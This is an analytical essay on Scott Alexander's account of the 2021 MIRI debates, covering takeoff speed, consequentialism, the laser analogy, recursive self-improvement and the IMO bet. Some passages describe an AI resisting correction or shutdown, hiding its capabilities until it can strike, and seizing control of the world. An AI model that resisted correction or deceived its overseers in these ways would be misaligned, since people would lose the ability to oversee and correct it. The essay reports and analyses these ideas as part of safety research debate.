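Ngo then asked how much extra reward such an AI would get from modelling humans, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky said that nobody's ancestors earned evolutionary rewards for building nuclear power plants, yet the genes that helped them chip handaxes and scheme against one another also enabled humans to build reactors. Ngo replied that this happens only when learners have to pick up new goals in every generation, as humans do. His reply specifically addressed Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument and deserved a proper response, but they dropped the point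 because Ngo thought they had already covered it.

### Does consequentialism predict anything?

At the end of the second talk, Ngo said that Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake about recursive self-improvement and consequentialism, relying too heavily on one very abstract idea each time. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this for much of the second log.

In 2008 Yudkowsky told Robin Hanson that AI could go far beyond human ability by improving itself. The rapid progress that followed came instead from developers training neural networks on far more hardware. Ngo took this as a warning. Even if recursive self-improvement was as powerful as Yudkowsky thought, the idea might be of little use for predicting the years before it began. Consequentialism might likewise describe some eventual AI well while other factors determined what earlier ones were like.

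Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed something but denied that the idea was at fault. He compared his situation to that of a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app. The company's theory about serving users may still be sound. Ngo answered that the forecast had always depended on the unstated premise that nothing else would make the idea much less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this and said people should learn to state such premises.

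Yudkowsky thought he had already allowed for surprises by telling people to prepare for a "miracle", his word for a hopeful development that his model doesn't predict. When Ngo pressed him, he put the chance of a miracle saving humanity at less than 10%, largely because people were so unprepared to make use of one. By then, Ngo was much less sure how much they disagreed about AI cognition.

Ngo also asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky's account of consequentialism draws on this theory, in which an agent weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky cited the Apollo program as strong evidence, since creatures that evolved to run around the savanna had also reached the moon. He added that people want some things more than others and that, if a regulation stops them from making money, they will look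 for a way around it.

Ngo objected that it is easy to find a theory that fits facts everyone already knows and then become too confident in it, which is why scientists test theories on new predictions. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two known examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans. He argued that people who refuse to draw conclusions from these examples still make predictions about AGI, but base those predictions on unstated theories. Someone lost in a forest without a map, he said, should still work out which way is north, though with less confidence than a map would give.

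This exchange doesn't resolve Ngo's doubt. Yudkowsky's examples don't test the disputed step, because people would want things and plan to get them whether or not training tends to produce AIs that resist their makers. But nobody could yet run the experiment Ngo most needed, and he had no rival theory with a better record. Yudkowsky did make one real advance prediction, that an AI trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to weigh outcomes and probabilities and use them to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

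None of this appears in the post. Alexander treats "consequentialist" as a word that needs translating, so his readers don't learn that Ngo questioned how much anyone could learn about the first powerful AIs from the concept.

### The laser analogy

In his notes of 12 September, Soares tried to explain why Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI to resist correction. He began with an example of a self-defeating plan, which trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, losing an orange for nothing. In a plan that works, the steps support one another, like the photons in a laser beam. Soares took this image from Yudkowsky, who had used it four days earlier.

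A plan for hitting a distant target also has to deal with obstacles, such as by refocusing the beam when there is fog or redirecting it when there are mirrors. Shutting an AI down is like scattering the beam, and trying to change its goal is like putting a mirror in the beam's path. People therefore want a plan that overcomes every kind of interference except their own. Soares called this a very unnatural thing to ask for, because the ability to get back on course is what makes the plan work.

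Yudkowsky had repeatedly corrected Ngo's summaries, but he answered this one with "GOOD ANALOGY." He said it explained why corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, is unnatural for a powerful planner. MIRI's index reprints the analogy as one of its three points about the log.

Alexander's post uses the chess program that seizes its reward to explain resistance, which makes the danger seem to depend on the program's odd goal. In Soares's version, almost any goal leads to resistance if the plan is good enough at reaching it. This is closer to what Yudkowsky told Ngo about the structure of planning, and it takes only a few sentences to explain.

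The analogy explains the worry but doesn't prove it. Soares himself wrote that a designer with enough understanding could build a mind whose plans fail in one chosen respect. A plan could also include people who review each step and change course when they like. Soares anticipated this objection and replied that if such a loop of humans and AI works, it is still a plan that steers events. That is true, but the people in the loop may do some of the steering.

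Soares also used the laser to describe Ngo's side. He guessed that Ngo found the argument plausible and concluded that people had better save the world without lasers. On this view, AlphaGo, GPT and the protein-folding program AlphaFold suggest that systems built from many shallow patterns might be enough. Soares expected such systems to fall short, and the dangerous problems to begin only after a shift to deeper planning. He thought this was close to the central disagreement. By leaving out the laser, Alexander lost a clear explanation of Yudkowsky's fear and a fair account of where Ngo differed.

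### Ngo's written case

On 25 September, Ngo wrote that he had spent much of the debate "poking Eliezer about his views" and now wanted to set out his own. He started with chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and DOTA, and protein folding, which people had expected to require much more general AI than they did. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

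In the document's margins, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed about some of this. Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that an AI would prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ended. He did not expect an AI to design nanomachines before then, which he considered a different order of problem. So they disagreed less about whether narrow systems could do impressive work than about whether that work could save anyone.

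Ngo rejected the idea that an AI must pass through a sudden change before it can reason about new subjects. He saw a continuous range from memorizing patterns to general intelligence, because he thought a system that memorizes enough patterns has to start understanding them. He admitted that he had come to this view only after the GPT models succeeded.

Humans seem to be a counterexample, since they can do so much that chimpanzees can't. Ngo replied that the two species have similar brains and separated too recently for a very different way of thinking to have evolved. He thought chimpanzees have a good deal of general intelligence but lack the small adaptations that would direct it towards learning useful skills. Humans also build up knowledge through culture, but AIs learn from human culture from the start, so they shouldn't get a sudden gain from it later. In a comment, Beth Barnes, another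 researcher, questioned the comparison because she thought predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do.

Ngo then said he was optimistic about what he called task-based reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI for doing well on bounded tasks, probably using human feedback. They might also use iterated amplification, in which people train stronger AIs with the help of AI assistants. He saw most of the risk in open-ended reinforcement learning, where an AI pursues long-term success in a rich environment. He expected this to take much longer, since real-world feedback is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. By then, he thought, AIs trained on bounded tasks would have changed the situation.

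Yudkowsky said he could agree with a version of this, but that it depended entirely on the limits on the tasks and hardly at all on human feedback. He also doubted that the need for environments would slow anyone down, because posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. These replies challenge Ngo's timetable, but the post leaves out how Ngo thought people might train useful AIs before dangerous ones.

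The document also covers politics, which Alexander hardly mentions. Ngo expected governments and society to put as much competent effort into reducing AI risk as they had into fighting COVID, partly because examples of misbehaving AI would accumulate. In the second log, Yudkowsky had cited the pandemic as evidence of government incompetence, and Ngo had accused him of picking out the pessimistic interpretations. Ngo later admitted that the measures he had in mind would take more effort than he had first allowed for. Yudkowsky also softened his position somewhat after Carl Shulman pointed out that all advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, which might make them easier to control. Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act is necessary partly because he doesn't expect governments to stop dangerous AI projects, so the argument bears directly on whether one is needed.

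### Which side lost more

Alexander's block quotations from the log contain more than three times as many words by Yudkowsky as by Ngo.

| Subject of the quotation | Yudkowsky | Ngo | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal acts | 248 | 0 | 0 |
| The hypothetical planner | 430 | 243 | 87 |
| Brains and cats | 262 | 47 | 0 |
| Total | 940 | 290 | 87 |

Yudkowsky's private answer to Alexander about probabilities adds another 55 words to his side. Some of the imbalance comes from the log itself, because Yudkowsky typed, by a rough count, somewhat more than twice as much as Ngo in the live chat. The rest comes from Alexander's choice of passages. He quotes the planner exchange almost whole, and the ratio there is under two to one. But the passage he then quotes on pivotal acts is entirely Yudkowsky's words, and the one on brains is mostly his.

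The post also leaves out good arguments by Yudkowsky. Besides the laser and the red car, Alexander omits Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo's suggestion that an AI might learn obedience as easily as it learns to maximize paperclips. Yudkowsky said that a simple goal can produce complicated behavior because the world is complicated, whereas an equally effective rulebook would need a vast number of rules. Alexander also omits how often Yudkowsky insisted that he was describing what happens by default and that safe AI is possible in principle.

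Despite these cuts, the post keeps Yudkowsky's main conclusion and several of his reasons for it. When Alexander omits one of Yudkowsky's arguments, he usually offers a substitute, such as GPT-∞, that leads to a similar conclusion. He replaces Ngo's case with Drexler's argument for tool AI, which leaves out the ordering claim.

The post says that Ngo hoped to rely on narrow tools. It also includes one of his thought experiments, about a machine that plans for imaginary situations, which he thought might be safer than an agent. It leaves out his best argument, for why he expected useful research to come before dangerous power-seeking, and doesn't explain what kind of training he had in mind.

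Ngo made this omission easier by mostly asking questions in the first log and scattering his reasons through it. When he asked Yudkowsky to summarize Ngo's position, Yudkowsky doubted that he could do it "in a non-straw way". But Ngo had stated the ordering claim himself in his 8 September summary, using 67 words, fewer than Alexander gave to Soares.

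## The Christiano debate retold: growth, analogies and the search for a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano didn't take turns for most of the argument in the April post, though it reads as if they did. Christiano wrote his side of the two longest exchanges more than three years before Yudkowsky wrote his replies. Alexander warns readers that he has merged several events into one, but he doesn't date his quotations, so readers can't see this gap from the post alone.

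### Where the quotations come from

The Astral Codex Ten post takes most of its long quotations from *Takeoff Speeds*, which Christiano published on 24 February 2018, and from Yudkowsky's comments on it.

| Passage in the April post | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's definition of slow takeoff | *Takeoff Speeds* | February 2018 |
| Christiano on what evolution selected chimpanzees for | *Takeoff Speeds* | February 2018 |
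| Yudkowsky's reply about chimpanzees | Comments on the essay | 14 September 2021, 18:38 |
| Yudkowsky on the lack of a forerunner to Bitcoin | Comments on the essay | 14 September 2021, 19:40 |
| Yudkowsky on minds a million times faster than ours | *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* | 2013 |
| Christiano on self-improvement | *Takeoff Speeds* | February 2018 |
| Yudkowsky's reply on self-improvement | Comments on the essay | 14 September 2021, 20:54 |
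| Gwern, Yudkowsky and Christiano on trend lines | Online comments | Late 2021 |
| Raemon's closing remarks | Online comment | Undated in the post |

Alexander introduces passages from Christiano's essay with phrases like "Paul answers". In the section on self-improvement, this makes Christiano appear to answer a question about computer hardware that Yudkowsky had put to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Christiano was replying to the general argument that self-improving AI would cause a sudden jump. Alexander then repeats part of Yudkowsky's reply after making his own argument about AI programming tools. He says only that Yudkowsky hates arguments "like" his, which is fair, but Yudkowsky was writing about Christiano's essay.

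The direct conversation is missing from the table because Alexander summarizes it without any long quotations. He also puts his own paraphrases in quotation marks there. For example, he has Christiano dismiss AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, on the grounds that "there wasn't enough interest in AI" to make progress continuous. In the log, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published that November, Christiano makes the narrower point that a jump like AlphaGo's is what happens when a field passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory.

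Alexander describes the earlier material as "potshots" from a distance, after which someone got the two men into one room. In fact, Yudkowsky had spent the evening attacking Christiano's essay in comments, and the chat in which Christiano defended it started 44 minutes after the last of them. It ran for two hours, until 0:14.

### The doubling criterion

Christiano defines slow takeoff by comparing how long the world economy takes to double. If output doubles every *T* years, it grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year.

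| Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (Alexander's figure for today) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano predicts a complete four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, and likewise an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Suppose output grows by 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in successive years. It has slightly more than doubled without doubling in any single year, so he is right whatever happens next. If output instead grows by 3% a year for three years and doubles in the fourth, it has again more than doubled over four years, but the one-year doubling began before those four years were over, so he is wrong.

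Alexander states the criterion correctly and explains it clearly. He also notices an oddity in it. If AIs kill everyone, the final burst of growth has to include whatever the AIs produce afterwards. Yudkowsky had made the same allowance, saying that if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling, he would happily argue that no four-year doubling would come first.

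Alexander leaves out most of Yudkowsky's reasons for disliking GDP as a measure. Yudkowsky expected GDP to stay on trend until the end because it tends to return to trend after a disturbance. He also thought Christiano could win on GDP and still be wrong about everything important. In one of his scenarios, a laboratory uses a language model to persuade voters on Twitter to open borders and allow more house-building. World output doubles in four years, and then someone builds the AI that kills everyone. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion, though the deadly AI might still arrive without warning.

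In explaining why takeoff speed matters, Alexander says that in a slow takeoff people will see the danger coming and have time to test weaker AIs and bring governments on board. Yudkowsky had attacked a similar assumption in the essay, that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by then. He pointed to COVID, which grew in fairly predictable waves while governments failed to build enough vaccine factories. The post leaves out his doubt that people would use the warning well.

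### Yudkowsky's four objections

Alexander says Yudkowsky has two "contingent" disagreements with Christiano and two "fundamental" ones. The contingent ones explain why growth figures might not show steady progress in AI. Regulators can keep useful machines off the market, and a dangerous AI can hide how capable it is. In the fundamental ones, Yudkowsky argues that AI progress itself will jump. Alexander illustrates the first with the atomic bomb, which a country either has or doesn't have. The second is that inventors succeed by finding "the secret sauce", a new idea that makes a machine work at all, after others have only built bigger versions of the old one.

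All four objections have some basis in the log, but Yudkowsky grouped them differently. At 17:22 he gave three reasons why an AI slightly worse than a world-changing one might have nothing like its impact:

- An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may not have 95% of the ability.
- The world may respond very differently to a small difference in ability.
- AI may improve itself, which has no close human precedent.

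Alexander's points about regulation and deception both belong to the second of these. Yudkowsky summed up the scheme as a chain from technology to cognition to impact, and he thought either link might not be smooth.

Regulation was more central to the chat than the word "contingent" suggests. Towards the end, Christiano said his main update was that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a hugely profitable model, because of regulation and general sluggishness, but thought someone might come out of nowhere with a lethal one. Yudkowsky agreed but added that the lethal system would also be the first to cross some threshold, perhaps by reaching the "real core of generality". He therefore relied on both kinds of objection.

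Alexander also understates Yudkowsky's doubt that trillions of dollars would be invested in AI, calling him "mildly skeptical." In the chat, after Christiano suggested that AI revenues would probably be in the trillions too, Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Alexander is more careful about self-driving cars, writing that Yudkowsky thinks AI *might* destroy the world before most people can buy one. In the same chat, Yudkowsky listed such cars among the things people could see within ten years if the world lasted that long.

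To illustrate deception, Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ doubles every six months. It has reached 200 and needs 800 to build a superweapon, so it lies low for a year, and growth looks disappointing in the meantime. This example is his own, and it slightly changes Yudkowsky's argument, which was about incentives. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing will wait, because it would get caught, while one that can hide everything will strike. A small improvement therefore produces a large change in behavior, whether or not the first AI holds back on its ordinary work. Yudkowsky also expected people to keep secrets. A laboratory whose AI could almost build nanomachines would keep quiet, because showing it off would attract unwelcome attention and the laboratory couldn't yet save the world with it.

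Alexander's account of the atomic bomb is less accurate. He says there was no "slightly worse nuke" to act as a warning, and that Yudkowsky thinks AI progress will be discontinuous "even on the fundamental level". But Yudkowsky readily accepted that there are always precursors. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear pile reached criticality in Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, though not ones that flew 80% slower. He guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, people would be able to look back and identify its precursors. He denied only that a nearly complete precursor must have nearly the full effect.

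Alexander conveys this well at the start of the same section, with an example in which an AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. This example is closer to Yudkowsky's view than the contrast between contingent and fundamental objections that follows it.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains and separated about seven million years ago, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a modest change to a mind can produce an enormous change in what it can do.

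Christiano had anticipated the argument in 2018. He wrote that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for using technology or doing science, so it could easily have missed simple changes that would make them much better at both. He argued that the traits evolution optimizes improve gradually, while other traits may jump suddenly. AI developers will optimize for usefulness, so usefulness should rise more steadily. He accepted that the human case looks very unlike normal technological progress, but he thought the difference in what was being optimized was a simpler explanation than some special property of intelligence.

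Alexander explains this with a good analogy of his own. He imagines a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump overnight. A company that cared about profit would have hired salespeople years earlier, so its sales would never have risen so suddenly.

He then quotes Yudkowsky's answer, which is that chimpanzees are useless because they aren't general. Building a nuclear plant requires skill in many fields that no ape ever faced, and natural selection was never going to train an animal in each of them separately. Yudkowsky had already told Ngo that humans managed it by reusing abilities that evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes. He grants that the path to generality should look somewhat different when developers aim for it. GPT-3 and MuZero already handle a wider range of tasks than an animal at a similar stage would,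 though he thinks they do so shallowly.

The merging distorts the debate most here. Alexander quotes Christiano's paragraph about optimization, then presents Yudkowsky's passage as an answer to it. In the log, Yudkowsky wrote that passage in response to the essay's one-sentence summary. He only later pasted in the paragraph Alexander quotes and replied to it. Alexander leaves out that reply, which contains the stronger argument.

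In his actual reply, Yudkowsky first called Christiano's paragraph an argument from ignorance. He said Christiano had given a reason why AI might develop differently from apes, then gone back to assuming it would develop smoothly. But people do know something about how minds can be built, Yudkowsky argued. Evolution works by adding genes, and not very many at a time. If humans gained so many abilities at once, there must be some way to get them by adding a little to a chimpanzee. That is true whatever evolution was selecting for, because it concerns which designs are possible.

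Later that evening Yudkowsky conceded another part of Christiano's case. Christiano expected developers to reach general intelligence early, in systems weaker than humans, because generality is so useful. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but denied that it would add much time. Developers who saw such a system working could give it a hundred times more computing power, and he saw no reason why they would then have to wait five years for anything dangerous.

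So they agree on more than the post suggests. Christiano has good reason to think that the human jump doesn't predict a jump in the usefulness of AI, and Yudkowsky has good reason to think that a compact, very general design exists and that someone may find it. They still disagree about whether less general systems will transform the economy several years before anyone finds that design. The comparison with apes can't settle this, and Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't rule such systems out.

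Alexander concludes that Christiano convinced him not to give the analogy much weight. He also says Yudkowsky should stop mentioning chimpanzees if he wants to avoid arguing by analogy. This complaint is unfair. In the passage Alexander has just quoted, Yudkowsky says that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses a historical observation to learn about how much ability a given investment can produce. He was using apes as data for a model. The data may be weak, since evolution produced humans only once, but using them doesn't contradict his method.

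#### Seven million years in one

Alexander also calculates how quickly this step might go. He starts evolutionary history 500 million years ago, with the Cambrian period, and AI history with the Dartmouth conference, which he dates to 1955. The seven million years between chimpanzee and human intelligence are 1.4% of the first span. By 2022 the second was 67 years long, and 1.4% of that is 0.94 years. If both histories ran at the same pace, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year, which is too short for a four-year doubling in between.

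The arithmetic is correct, and Alexander calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced". He doesn't mention how much the result depends on the starting point.

| Start of evolutionary history | Years before present | Equivalent of 7 million years |
|---|---|---|
| First life | 3.8 billion | 6 weeks |
| Cambrian | 500 million | 11 months |
| First mammals | 200 million | 2.3 years |
| First primates | 65 million | 7 years |

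A slow takeoff fits comfortably if the calculation starts with primates. The September log contains neither this calculation nor the post's nearby claim that the number of neurons quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human.

### The argument about trend lines

Matthew Barnett, a commenter, observed that the GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend on Penn Treebank, a benchmark that tests how well language models predict a collection of text. This counts against Yudkowsky's view that the models appeared suddenly. The benchmark is usually scored by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 is like having to choose between 20 equally likely words.

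The writer Gwern replied that GPT-3 mattered because the trend *had* continued, when almost everyone who dismissed scaling expected it to stop. He also described progress as a stack of S-shaped curves, where each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, so the overall line keeps rising only if someone finds the next method. Go programs, for instance, had stagnated before AlphaGo introduced a new approach.

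Alexander decides that Gwern's point is true but mostly irrelevant. He is right about Yudkowsky's case, because if the next curve fails to appear, progress slows down, which is the opposite of a sudden takeoff. But the point does weaken any confident extrapolation, including Christiano's.

Gwern's second reply was that the score doesn't show what a model can do. A score of 0.80 doesn't explain why a model at that level is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless. OpenAI's researchers might have believed in scaling, but in 2015 they couldn't have said at what size models would become interesting. Alexander restates this well. An AI might improve by one point a year for 20 years and still be useless, then gain one more point and be able to take over the world.

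Alexander confuses two units, though this doesn't affect the argument. He asks when an AI will reach a perplexity of 0.62, but perplexity can't go below 1, the value for perfect prediction. Gwern's figures are in bits per character, a related measure that can go below 1, and Alexander's 0.62 presumably is too.

Yudkowsky joined in and compared gradualism to a shell game. Someone points to a smooth line, then tells the audience to expect smooth abilities, even though the abilities people care about jump around above it. Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was happy to predict the number of jobs AI does, the money people pay for it or its results on current benchmarks. If Yudkowsky thought those were the wrong measures, he could suggest others.

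Alexander interprets this as "a kind of argument from incredulity", meaning that Christiano just can't believe AI would have no measurable effects before the end. But Christiano was asking for a test. In the comments under the September log, he told Yudkowsky that if many plausible trends were going to break, a gradualist should do worse at predicting them, so the two of them could start naming trends and find out. Yudkowsky objected that someone can always find a straight line afterwards, once they know which graph to draw. Both points are reasonable. Gwern is right that a smooth benchmark can't show when danger begins, but as Christiano rightly argues, someone who never predicts what will jump, or when, can't claim credit for each jump that happens.

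### The live debate and the verdict

Alexander found the live chat "kind of disappointing". He says Yudkowsky and Christiano were on their best behavior, "by which I mean boring", and spent most of the time trying to locate their disagreement. He is right about how they spent the time, but they were not on their best behavior. Christiano said that Yudkowsky's model seemed "crazy" and that some of his theories were "bonkers", and at one point he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky was failing to understand him or being annoying on purpose. Yudkowsky referred throughout to Christiano's view as "the Prophecy".

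Alexander's post leaves out why Yudkowsky and Christiano were annoyed with each other. Yudkowsky had written that people who accept essays like Christiano's get "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano replied that anyone who says this must have been making predictions, and he spent much of the evening asking Yudkowsky for some. Alexander mentions only Yudkowsky's request that Christiano make his forecasts concrete, so only Christiano appears to be pressed for predictions.

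They did make some headway, which the post leaves out entirely. Christiano predicted that Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, would begin by earning less than $10 million a year and then roughly double its value annually. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" but Christiano's curve. Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, although a similar bet had gone against him over the previous year, when Nvidia's shares rose 70% and his other semiconductor holdings 50%.

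The post also omits Yudkowsky's best account of why the two men disagree, which he wrote the following afternoon. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovators need to believe in secrets, meaning discoverable facts that most people don't yet know. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's view leaves no room for such secrets in AI. On that view, nobody could spend $1 billion on the path that leads to AGI before someone else had spent $100 million on it, because everyone would already know which path it was. Yudkowsky accepted that some industries, such as chipmaking, work this way, but he thought the important prototype more often appears away from where the money is going. The Wright brothers, for example, received hardly any of the world's spending on transport.

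This identifies a factual question that Christiano's view depends on, which is how efficiently companies find and fund promising research. Alexander comes close to it when he explains that Christiano expects heavy investment to fill in the gaps. But he leaves out the argument about secrets, so readers don't learn why Yudkowsky thought the money might go to the wrong place.

Alexander also leaves out other people's contributions. He mentions Ajeya Cotra only to say that Yudkowsky had the same argument with her and that she is married to Christiano, and he doesn't mention Carl Shulman. In a later log, Cotra said she didn't feel that GPT-3 lacked some core of generality, and she expected systems like it to progress smoothly to human level and beyond. That is a more direct denial of Yudkowsky's picture than anything Alexander quotes from Christiano. Shulman argued that an animal with no hands,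 living on grass or plankton, might gain several times less from being clever than a human does. If so, the rarity of intelligent species is weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. This argument would have been useful in Alexander's section on apes.

Rob Bensinger asked another good question in the log where Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed prototypes and betting. Whether some undiscovered algorithm could do science as well as a person without much computing power is a fact about the world, so he was confused about what the claim that innovations are almost always low-impact added to the argument. The post goes through rounds of analogies, which Alexander compares to a tennis match in which anyone can return any shot, but it never addresses this question.

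Alexander's verdict is "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". He bases it on a forecasting question and a reader survey, so it reflects the audience's opinions, not an assessment of the arguments. "Absolutely" means that most forecasters still sided with Christiano, and "directionally" means that some had moved towards Yudkowsky. The survey doesn't support "absolutely", since it ended on Yudkowsky's side of the scale.

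Alexander's own judgments, scattered through the post, favour Christiano more clearly. He gives up the ape analogy, and he says that someone predicting a huge cliff just out of sight needs more evidence than someone predicting that the gentle slope will continue. He could have based a verdict on these reasons, but he scores the audience instead, which makes the ending sound more even than his account of the debate.

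### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. They get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points. The IMO Grand Challenge is to build an AI that can win a gold medal.

Yudkowsky and Christiano exchanged predictions in November 2021, in the comments under the log of their chat. This was about two months after the chat, though Alexander says they found something to bet on "three months later". Yudkowsky guessed that he might be more optimistic about AI proving theorems. Christiano thought the challenge was significantly more than five years away and gave it roughly a 1% chance of being met in 2024. A reader then posted a public forecast of about 8% by 2025, and Yudkowsky doubled it. Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate considerably.

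Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the final terms that February:

| Event, at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built beforehand can win gold | 8% | 16% |
| An AI built beforehand can solve the hardest problem | 4% | No prediction |

The stake was credibility. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had, and log₂(16/8) = 1. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. The amounts differ so much because both men thought a gold medal unlikely, with even Yudkowsky putting the odds at about five to one against.

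Alexander reports that Yudkowsky thinks AI is "a little bit more likely" to win the IMO "before 2025". Yudkowsky's and Christiano's probabilities differed by eight percentage points, so "a little bit" is fair, although it hides the fact that one was twice the other. "Before 2025" is wrong, because the terms of the bet include the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky's original claim was even looser, that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

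The error changes who won, because Google DeepMind's systems reached only silver-medal standard in 2024, so Christiano would have won under Alexander's wording. Gold came in July 2025. OpenAI announced, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), that an experimental language model had worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that both systems scored 35 points out of 42, solving problems 1 to 5 and failing on problem 6.

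Before that contest, Christiano had commented on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to explain how he would judge the bet. He would concede if there was a credible announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough problems fully correctly within the time limit. He would accept proofs in ordinary language and trust a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He wouldn't give partial credit, but that didn't affect the five complete solutions.

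The market was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved "yes", "with Paul confirming", so Yudkowsky won. Christiano's other prediction seems to have held, since neither system solved problem 6, which his rules normally make the hardest.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which means treating the result as a little over twice as likely with a hard takeoff as without one. He would also take it as evidence that engineering effort matters more than gradual scaling. But he said the update would be smaller if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

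He also gave reasons why the bet is weak evidence about the main dispute. Theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in the field. His view is about progress in crowded, profitable fields, so a surprise in a neglected one doesn't count heavily against it. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. In his later comment on Manifold, he added that his estimate had changed so much within a week, with no new AI results, that the episode wasn't really about forecasting AI. But he admitted that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

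Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that we can learn little from the medals, even about mathematical ability. By bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. With a different set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold.

A surprisingly early medal is evidence that AI mathematics improved faster than Christiano expected, but not that it improved in a jump. Winning silver one year and gold the next looks fairly gradual, as far as an annual contest can show. Alexander's advice to "update a little towards Eliezer" was about right, and he admitted that he hadn't worked out how the bet connected to the rest of the debate.

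In the comments on the bet, Christiano proposed another bet that was much closer to the subject. He gave a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But he acknowledged that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

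## The self-improvement argument that Alexander rebuilt

Alexander thinks recursive self-improvement is the subject Yudkowsky most wants to discuss, and it is also where Alexander has the most trouble following him. In the April post on Astral Codex Ten, he quotes Yudkowsky's main argument in full, says he "got a bit confused" by it, and then makes the case for a sudden takeoff in his own way. He tells readers this, so they can compare the two versions.

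Alexander opens with a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which imagines asking Ray Kurzweil whether computer chips would still take a year and a half to improve if the minds designing them ran a million times faster than human minds. Alexander calculates that the time would naively shrink to 0.000015 years, but he has dropped a zero. The correct figure is 0.0000015 years, or about 47 seconds rather than almost eight minutes. The slip doesn't affect his point, and he adds a sensible caveat that other inputs would dominate at such speeds. Fast minds would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

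Alexander also says the paper shows that self-improvement "common-sensically has to cause an intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky is more tentative in the abstract, where he says he is posing open questions about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the ability a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself.

### Mediocre before great

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so he expects runaway growth to begin without a jump. He knew the opposing argument, that some systems "fizzle out" after a few improvements while others keep finding more. He thought he had answered it elsewhere in the essay by arguing that developers will build general abilities into AI as early as they can.

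Yudkowsky replied by comparing AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. For AI, the equivalent is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky wrote that between factors of 0.999 and 1.001 there is "a very huge gap in output behavior". An AI only slightly better than its predecessor could therefore have a completely different effect.

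He also argued that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time on an evolutionary scale. He suggested that the equivalent gap for AI might be a month, or even an hour. Alexander quotes this without discussing it. On the scale he uses elsewhere in the post to compare evolution with AI research, the gap would be about 12 hours.

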